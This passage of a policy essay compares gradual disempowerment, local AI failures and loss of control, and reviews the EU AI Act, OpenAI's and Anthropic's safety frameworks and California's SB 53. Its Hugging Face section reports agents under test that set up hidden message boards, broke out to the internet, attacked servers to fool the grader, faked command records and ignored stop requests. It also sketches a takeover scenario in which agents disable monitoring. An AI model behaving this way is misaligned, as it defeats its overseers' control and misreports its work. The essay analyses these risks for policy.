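The fifth step makes B existential. B leaves power with a few firms and states, and competition then pushes even the people who run them to give up that power. No AI system has to disobey its user for this to happen. Humanity ends up without power over its own future, as it would under C.

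Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a state income but have almost no influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin, who puts gradual loss of control in its own category, also describes how displaced labour could leave people unable to afford to survive. He adds that managing this risk would depend in large part on how society absorbs AI and looks after people's needs.

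Absolute disempowerment is clearly existential if it lasts. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. But Bostrom's test requires the situation to be dismal, and a comfortable population might not find it so.

The best historical evidence for their argument comes from states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments treat them with great care because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it, and that pensioners live in societies that depend on their children's work. Every society so far has needed human labour. As Kulveit and colleagues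 point out, this makes labour's political importance easy to overlook. It also means nobody has seen what happens when a society stops needing it.

### What would make the damage permanent

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and she cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those economies recovered, which weakens the example. Tight connections explain why a collapse would reach every region and leave no unharmed neighbour to send help, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries. The perfect storm scenario better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh also mentions, in which the accumulated harms lead only to catastrophe.

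*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a stronger account of permanence, in which the damage destroys the means of repairing it. After a benefits scandal like A, claimants can sue, vote, protest or talk to journalists. Once B is complete, courts and elections might still exist but have little effect on what AI-run agencies do. Using one institution to repair another can also shift the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state doesn't depend on them.

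Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was very rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

People might well stop the process before it got that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers account for feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that improves them. People organise when machines threaten their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals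 displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, since the European Union's welfare states may absorb job losses better than the United States would.

This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does expect resistance. She describes citizens who oppose surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and her diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries. The historical examples are also only modestly reassuring. The machine-breakers mostly lost, even though factories and armies then depended on human labor. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

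Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves in time, but that doesn't guarantee they will once machines are smarter than people. Resistance seems likely to work only if it comes early. This makes B more urgent, especially if wages rise before they collapse, because most people would then have little reason to protest while protest could still succeed.

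### Which harms accumulate

If enough small harms can end civilisation, almost any harm might count as existential. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario includes only those that could seriously affect whole systems. But she leaves open how to set the threshold at which a social risk becomes critical.

Her comparison with climate change suggests a test for whether harms accumulate. Emissions add up because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Harms from AI likewise add up only if they have lasting effects, such as distrust, lost skills, insecure software or wealth in fewer hands. B has large lasting effects, while A has much smaller ones because the agency restores the payments, and the scandal may even lead to better safeguards. The harm from A would accumulate if dozens of agencies made the same mistake, or if they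 dismissed the officials who knew how to check the system's decisions.

Counting A as an existential risk would also give it a weight that nobody can check. In the earlier illustration, A was as bad as 400 deaths. If A raised the probability of a collapse that killed everyone by more than one in 20 million, that added risk would outweigh the direct harm. Nobody could measure a change that small, and A might even lower the probability by prompting reform. Critics object to tiny, unmeasurable probabilities in Bostrom's case for C, and the same objection applies here. The direct harm to 20,000 people is a better reason to prevent A.

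Warning signs of a decisive catastrophe would include AI systems deceiving their testers, gaining access they shouldn't have or improving very suddenly. Detecting gradual disempowerment requires watching society as well. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Recovery times might be another sign. If each blackout, market crash or administrative scandal takes longer to put right than the last, society is probably losing resilience.

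None of these indicators shows when a loss becomes irreversible, and neither paper predicts how much any indicator will change by a given date, so ten uneventful years would not refute either argument. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact, and she lists early warning signs as an open problem.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was an operational harm, because the agents took over company servers and obtained some private data. It is also evidence about C, because no person had told the agents to do it.

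OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test of 898 problems, and had relaxed the safeguards it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on those problems caused much of what followed. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages on a shared software service and to reach the internet through it.

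Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the test answers within hours. But they expected the marking software to check how they had obtained the answers, so most joined the attack to learn how the marking worked and how to fool it. The software made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

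All this can be seen as a containment fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how important those findings were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. On this reading, the intrusion is a fault like A, and its remedies are the familiar ones of proper isolation, better monitoring and tests that can be passed.

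In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, gives her personal view that the incident is a warning of loss of control. She was struck by the scale of the cooperation, and by agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained a faked command, though the fakes she saw were small and fairly obvious tests. She feels the incident is more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could draw in newer models and disable the monitoring, and as staff delegated more of their work, it might come to control the company's AI development.

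"More than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has defined the scale. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, notes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the marking software. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

The containment fault explains only part of the incident. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI found that similar cheating and forbidden messaging had become more common during training. After the company rebuilt the affected service in early July, agents set up a new message board almost at once, although the rebuild wasn't designed to prevent that. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers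 intend) as of security, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The investigators didn't examine the safeguards, so the claim that ordinary guardrails would have caught the agents rests on OpenAI's word.

Better isolation is sensible on either reading. The readings differ on whether it will be enough once the agents are more capable, and one incident can't settle that. The intrusion's damage places it near A, a local harm that people can repair, but it is much more important as evidence about C. A register that sorted incidents by damage alone would therefore rank it too low.

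Cotra's scenario also has features of both paths. It ends with AI systems seizing power, but this depends on companies, governments and armies relying on them more and more. Slowing that reliance would help reduce both kinds of existential risk.

### Measures that serve several purposes

If small harms can build towards large ones, a measure that reduces several of them may be worth more than its immediate benefits. In the earlier illustration, a $10 million audit of a benefits system prevented harm equal to 32 deaths. Suppose the audit programme also trained inspectors who could later examine advanced AI, and this cut the probability of C by one in a billion. That would prevent another 8 expected deaths. Someone who rejected this second benefit would still have reason to fund the audit because of the first.

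Recording AI failures would also serve more than one purpose. METR has proposed, according to The Decoder, that AI companies systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Government agencies could log wrong decisions in the same way, which would reveal a failure like A sooner. An official with the power to overrule a system can restore a claimant's payments, and a law requiring such officials slows B because the state still needs people. Human review would do less against a superintelligence that could deceive the reviewer.

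Kasirzadeh proposes two levels of oversight. A central body would supervise the most advanced AI, much as international agencies monitor nuclear materials. Separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when looking for risks to the whole banking system.

Some measures help with one harm but worsen another. Central control of advanced AI is meant to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but it gives a few officials and companies more power, which is part of gradual disempowerment. Training each AI system to obey its user also helps prevent a takeover, but obedient systems are more useful to employers and may replace workers faster. Limits on automation would slow gradual disempowerment at an economic cost, and countries without such limits would gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard these limits mostly as stopgaps,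 and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Where measures do overlap, people can support them for different reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this in 2021 to researchers divided between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They borrowed legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical step without agreeing on the principles behind it. Judges do this when they agree on a verdict but not on a theory of law.

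Such agreements are most likely to break down when somebody has to write the details. A law on incident reporting, for example, must define an incident. A definition based on damage will cover a simple program that stops 20,000 people's benefits, but may miss agents that escape from a test and hurt nobody. One based on dangerous behaviour by AI agents will cover the escape but may miss the benefits program. The law could require reports of both, but an agency that can carry out only a few investigations a year would still have to decide which to investigate first.

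## The EU AI Act: one law with two rankings

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both a faulty benefits program and AI agents that escape from a test, but in separate parts. One part ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do to the people affected. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and requires their developers to assess a short list of very large dangers. The Act has no rule for comparing harms between the two parts.

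### Ranking by use

The first ranking sorts uses of AI into four tiers. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

| Tier | Examples | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; manipulation of vulnerable people | Ban |
| High risk | Medical diagnosis, biometric identification, hiring, credit | Detailed duties |
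| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | Few duties or none |

The provider of a high-risk system must look for possible harms throughout the system's life, including harms from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also check the data, keep records, test for accuracy and security, and make sure people can oversee the system. The system must pass a conformity assessment on these points before it goes on sale.

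The tiers are coarse, since a hiring filter and a tool for diagnosing cancer share the same one. Canada's government makes finer distinctions among its own projects. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe, officials who want to automate a decision about people must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, and the resulting score places the project on one of four levels. Projects on the top level, such as those that automate parole decisions, need external review and yearly recertification.

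Article 7 of the Act lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk tier. The criteria include the scale of the harm, how much the people affected depend on the outcome, and whether anyone can correct or reverse it. Under the July 2026 amendments (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an addition within three months.

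Dependence can change the order of two harms, and it isn't one of the six measures used so far. A faulty film recommender might annoy 20 million people, a thousand times as many as harm A affects, but they can ignore its suggestions, whereas a claimant in A can't take her case to another benefits agency. Reversibility counts slightly against listing A, because the agency can repay the money. Harm C would rank highest on all three criteria, but they don't cover it because they apply to uses of AI, and losing control of a system is not a use.

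### Ranking by model

The second ranking has only two levels, general-purpose models with systemic risk and those without. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* quotes the legal definition, which has three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
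- It can spread at scale through the products and firms that rely on the model.

Harms much smaller than an existential catastrophe can meet these conditions. The examples in the Act's preamble include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". An event could therefore count as systemic even if it left most of the world unaffected, and the definition has no higher class for an event that ends human history.

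The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A machine doing a million billion of these every second would need more than 300 years to reach that total. Regulators can count operations fairly easily, but the count is only an indirect measure of danger. Arda thought in 2024 that the threshold was far too high. The independent experts who led the drafting of the rules for these models worried instead that it would cover too many models. They wrote the rules with 5–15 companies in mind, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon exceed the threshold. Both concerns can be valid, because a fixed threshold can miss small, dangerous models and include large, outdated ones.

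Those rules are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier AI. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits every signatory to assess four risks:

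- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents,** for example if a model makes a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control,** when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence,** meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation,** meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

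For each of these, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one its model has not reached. For loss of control, one tier might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server, and the next the ability to do so unnoticed. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

The company then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. Severity here means the total size of the harm, which one of the Code's sample formats expresses in euros of damage. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. But the Code sets no acceptable level, unlike some American state laws that define catastrophe by the number of deaths or dollars of damage. Each company proposes its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission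 that enforces these rules.

The Code treats risks to fundamental rights less strictly than the four compulsory risks. Discrimination and loss of privacy are on a longer list of examples, along with concentration of power and risks to economic security, democratic processes and the environment. A company must draw on this list when it considers what harm its model could do, but it decides which of those risks are systemic. If it decides that discrimination is systemic, it must analyse that risk as it would the compulsory four. It may still use looser criteria for what is acceptable if measurable tiers don't suit the risk, which the Code doesn't allow for the compulsory four.

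### Irreversibility, speed and scale

Bostrom's case for ranking existential risk first depends on permanence. In the Code, permanence is only one of six "contributing characteristics" that help a company decide whether a risk is systemic. The other five are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, that it can happen faster than people can respond, that it can set off other risks, and that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

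The Code does not weight these characteristics. A harm can be systemic without being irreversible, and an irreversible harm is systemic only if it meets the legal definition. The entry on irreversibility also covers damage that people could repair with extraordinary effort, so it would include both human extinction and the ruin of a power grid that takes five years to rebuild.

Two of the six characteristics, speed and disproportionate harm from a few actors, fit a sudden attack better than a slow change. The list therefore slightly favors C over B, although B could satisfy most of the others. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, however, reports that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative, not sudden.

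The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully, and signatories agree to consider current trends in research and adoption. This helps C, because a company can't cite limited evidence as a reason to leave loss of control out of its assessment.

### The three harms in both rankings

| Harm | Ranking by use | Ranking by model |
|---|---|---|
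| A: benefits stopped | Very probably high-risk | Normally outside |
| B: work and power concentrated | Covers some of the tools involved, but not their combined effect | On the list of examples; companies decide whether it is systemic |
| C: control lost for good | No tier | Compulsory assessment, as loss of control |

A fits the description of a high-risk use because a malfunction could affect people's rights and well-being. The resulting duties address the ways A could go wrong. Testing might reveal the fault before anyone loses money, records would help officials trace it, and human oversight would give someone the authority to restore a payment. The Code hardly applies to A because it covers models, not the systems that agencies build or buy. A would also not meet the legal definition of systemic risk, since a decades-old statistical program could make the same mistake.

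The law covers C under loss of control, a category that ranges from an agent ignoring an instruction to stop to a superintelligence permanently disempowering humanity. A company must assess the whole range, but the Code doesn't require it to give the most severe outcomes more weight. The Code's warning signs do suit C. They include power-seeking, the ability to evade human oversight, and collusion with other AI systems, which is what the agents that used a forbidden message board in July 2026 did.

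B has no clear place in either ranking. A hiring tool is high-risk, but the duties attached to it concern how well it works and how it treats applicants, not how many jobs a firm may automate. In the Code, economic security and concentration of power are only examples. Even a conscientious company would find B hard to assess, because each company examines its own models, while B results from thousands of firms adopting many different ones. The companies that would gain power also judge whether that gain is acceptable. The EU has competition, tax and labour laws that bear on B, so B's weak position in the AI Act doesn't mean that European governments are ignoring it.

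### The order in which the duties arrive

The two rankings were meant to take full effect at about the same time, but the July amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, which had been due on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models that day. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

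| Date | What starts to apply | Harm affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans | None of the three |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | C |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None of the three |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | A, if the system is new |
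| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | None of the three |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | A, if the system is already in use |

Suppose an agency already uses the faulty program, and the program begins to stop payments in January 2027. The agency would finish restoring them by January 2029, nineteen months before it had to comply with the Act. Claimants would have some protection in the meantime, because EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, including automated decisions.

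In practice, the delay puts C ahead of A. For sixteen months, the AI Office can penalise a developer for a poor assessment of loss of control, while no authority can enforce the high-risk duties against the supplier of a benefits system. This doesn't mean that lawmakers consider A less important. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the amendments to "certain implementation challenges". It is also easier to start by supervising a handful of AI developers than every hospital, employer and benefits office in Europe.

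The penalties suggest a different ranking. Breaking the new ban on intimate images can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.4 billion, compared with €600 million for failing to manage a systemic risk. The gap may reflect blame rather than harm, since a seller can know whether it is breaking a ban, whereas a developer that underestimates loss of control may have made an honest mistake. Shutting a model out of the European market could also cost its developer far more than either fine.

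The AI Office has started cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission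 would confirm only that it had asked for information.

Whether the Act applies to models under test matters a great deal for C. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This approach works for harms like the Hugging Face intrusion, because a fine afterwards gives every developer a reason to isolate its test models better, but a fine would come too late for C.

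The Code does cover the earlier stage. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assess risks during development as well as after release, and to stop developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. If the courts reject that view, the part of the Act most relevant to superintelligence will depend heavily on voluntary promises.

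### Too narrow, or too speculative

Critics of ranking by use point out that it can miss harm to a whole society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives the example of subtle political manipulation that changes an election result without violating any one person's rights. Checking each use separately might not reveal this harm. Lawmakers can reply that the second ranking exists to catch such harms, and the Code makes manipulation a compulsory subject. This reply is much weaker for B, and the rules don't cover every developer. Arda criticises the exceptions for open-source models and the exclusion of systems designed only for military purposes. The military exclusion is a large gap for anyone who thinks an arms race is the most likely route to C.

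The opposite complaint is that the Code favours speculative dangers over proven ones. Its compulsory list includes loss of control, although nobody has ever permanently lost control of a powerful system, but omits discrimination by AI, which is well documented. The Act's preamble strengthens this complaint because it mentions bias and discrimination in the same passage as weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The drafters therefore had some basis for putting discrimination on the list.

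The drafters can defend their choice by citing the legal definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Weak models also discriminate, so much of the harm from discrimination falls outside the definition, however serious it is. On this view, the four risks are compulsory because they are distinctive to frontier models, and making them compulsory doesn't imply that they matter more than discrimination.

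Recent events also make the four look less speculative. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that AI systems attacked European computer networks in 2026 in loss-of-control incidents. They urge the EU to enforce the frontier rules in full and develop ways to check what companies declare about their own models. The incidents show that loss of control in the Code's broad sense is real, but they don't establish how likely C is.

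Defenders of the Code can also say that discrimination falls under the other ranking, which covers hiring, credit and similar decisions in detail. That was a good answer when the two sets of duties were due to take effect together, but the delay has weakened it. Uuk notes that certain users of high-risk systems will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but only from 2 December 2027. The Commission is still collecting comments on the form for these assessments.

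## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and US state laws: thresholds for catastrophic harm

The EU's Code of Practice leaves each company to propose how much risk it will accept, whereas American state laws and the safety policies of leading AI companies set thresholds in advance, some of them in deaths or dollars of damage. Companies have special duties for harms above a threshold, such as testing models for them, publishing a plan to prevent them or delaying a release. Ordinary product rules, lawsuits and other laws cover lesser harms.

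### Five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy for deciding which dangers the company must guard against before it releases a model. A risk gets the closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if it passes five tests:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
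3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: the same people could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

A risk must pass every test to be tracked, so a very high score on one can't make up for failing another. For example, few harms are more severe than a nuclear attack, but OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

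Three risk categories met OpenAI's criteria. Each has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it could create a danger without precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the laboratory work for a biological threat without human help |
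| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

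OpenAI tracks self-improvement because very fast AI research could outpace human oversight. This is the tracked category closest to harm C, permanent loss of control to a superintelligence. But OpenAI puts most of the abilities a system would need to escape control in a lower class, "Research Categories", which has no High or Critical level. These abilities include copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and hiding its abilities during tests. OpenAI said it did not track self-copying because its accounts of how this could lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough. C therefore ranks lower than its severity would suggest, because its early stages are hard to measure.

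### Why persuasion dropped out

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. Its Critical level, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the change as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

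OpenAI said it moved persuasion from the framework to its ordinary policies because many of the problems need a response from society as a whole and the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates covert influence campaigns. However, the results of persuasion tests can't hold up a release.

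The second reason is stronger than it may look, because the definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A rigged election can badly damage a democracy without directly causing any of these. Propaganda that works over several years would probably fail the fifth test too. The EU's Code, which counts harm to society as a whole, makes manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. The two documents treat persuasion differently mainly because they count different kinds of harm.

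The first reason is weaker because pandemics and cyberattacks also need a society-wide response, and OpenAI tracks both. Mowshowitz found the argument unpersuasive. He added that o3, one of OpenAI's models, had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, which would have committed the company to studying the danger without first agreeing on a way to measure it.

### What a Critical rating set in motion

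On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In another assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, in an attack that only required the victim to open a file.

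Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted only some of its work. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the rating was only part of the cause. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

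The evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face intrusion, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and left nearby systems as bait. Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

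OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework attaches no number to that phrase. When version 2 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance, the framework isn't much of a commitment. The level matters because, at a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts with no other safeguards in the way would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. OpenAI does have further layers, including programs that look for abuse and watch risky accounts. But OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, is also the one judging whether all the layers together are good enough.

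### The unfinished rewrite

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

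No third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, so the five tests of April 2025 still apply. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups the practices by stage, from sealed-off research environments to protections after release.

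The biggest change so far is in monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and they must pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, Constantin reports, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

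OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It hopes this documentation will eventually resemble a safety case, the reasoned argument about risk that operators make in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

These changes partly reorder the risks but keep the same categories. Version 2 applies mainly to models that OpenAI is about to deploy, though it has extra rules for Critical models in development. The new measures apply earlier because a model might do damage while still in training. Loss of control has become a much more prominent concern at OpenAI, although most of the abilities that could lead to it remain in the lower class.

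### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company described as voluntary when it announced version 3.0 in February (Anthropic, 2026). The policy covers the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and separate documents cover other legal duties. The policy's capability thresholds appear in a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

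Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August under the policy, covers catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It also updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both of which overlap with OpenAI's list. The clearest difference is misalignment, which Anthropic assesses separately and at length, while OpenAI treats many of the abilities involved as research questions. Harms like A (benefits wrongly stopped) and B (the concentration of work and power) do not resemble any of these dangers.

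Anthropic's report also assesses how likely each kind of misalignment is and how much harm to expect from it, and it treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. This is closer to calculating expected loss than to checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can distinguish two dangers that a threshold would group together.

Critics are more concerned about what happens once a model crosses a threshold. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's head, Dario Amodei, answered by listing sacrifices it had made as precautions, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Those sacrifices are real, but a company that decides on precautions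 case by case can also decide not to take them.

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less once a similar model is available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful company weaken everyone's thresholds, which is a good argument for putting them in law.

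### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, puts numbers on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

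- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but the law doesn't forbid them from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

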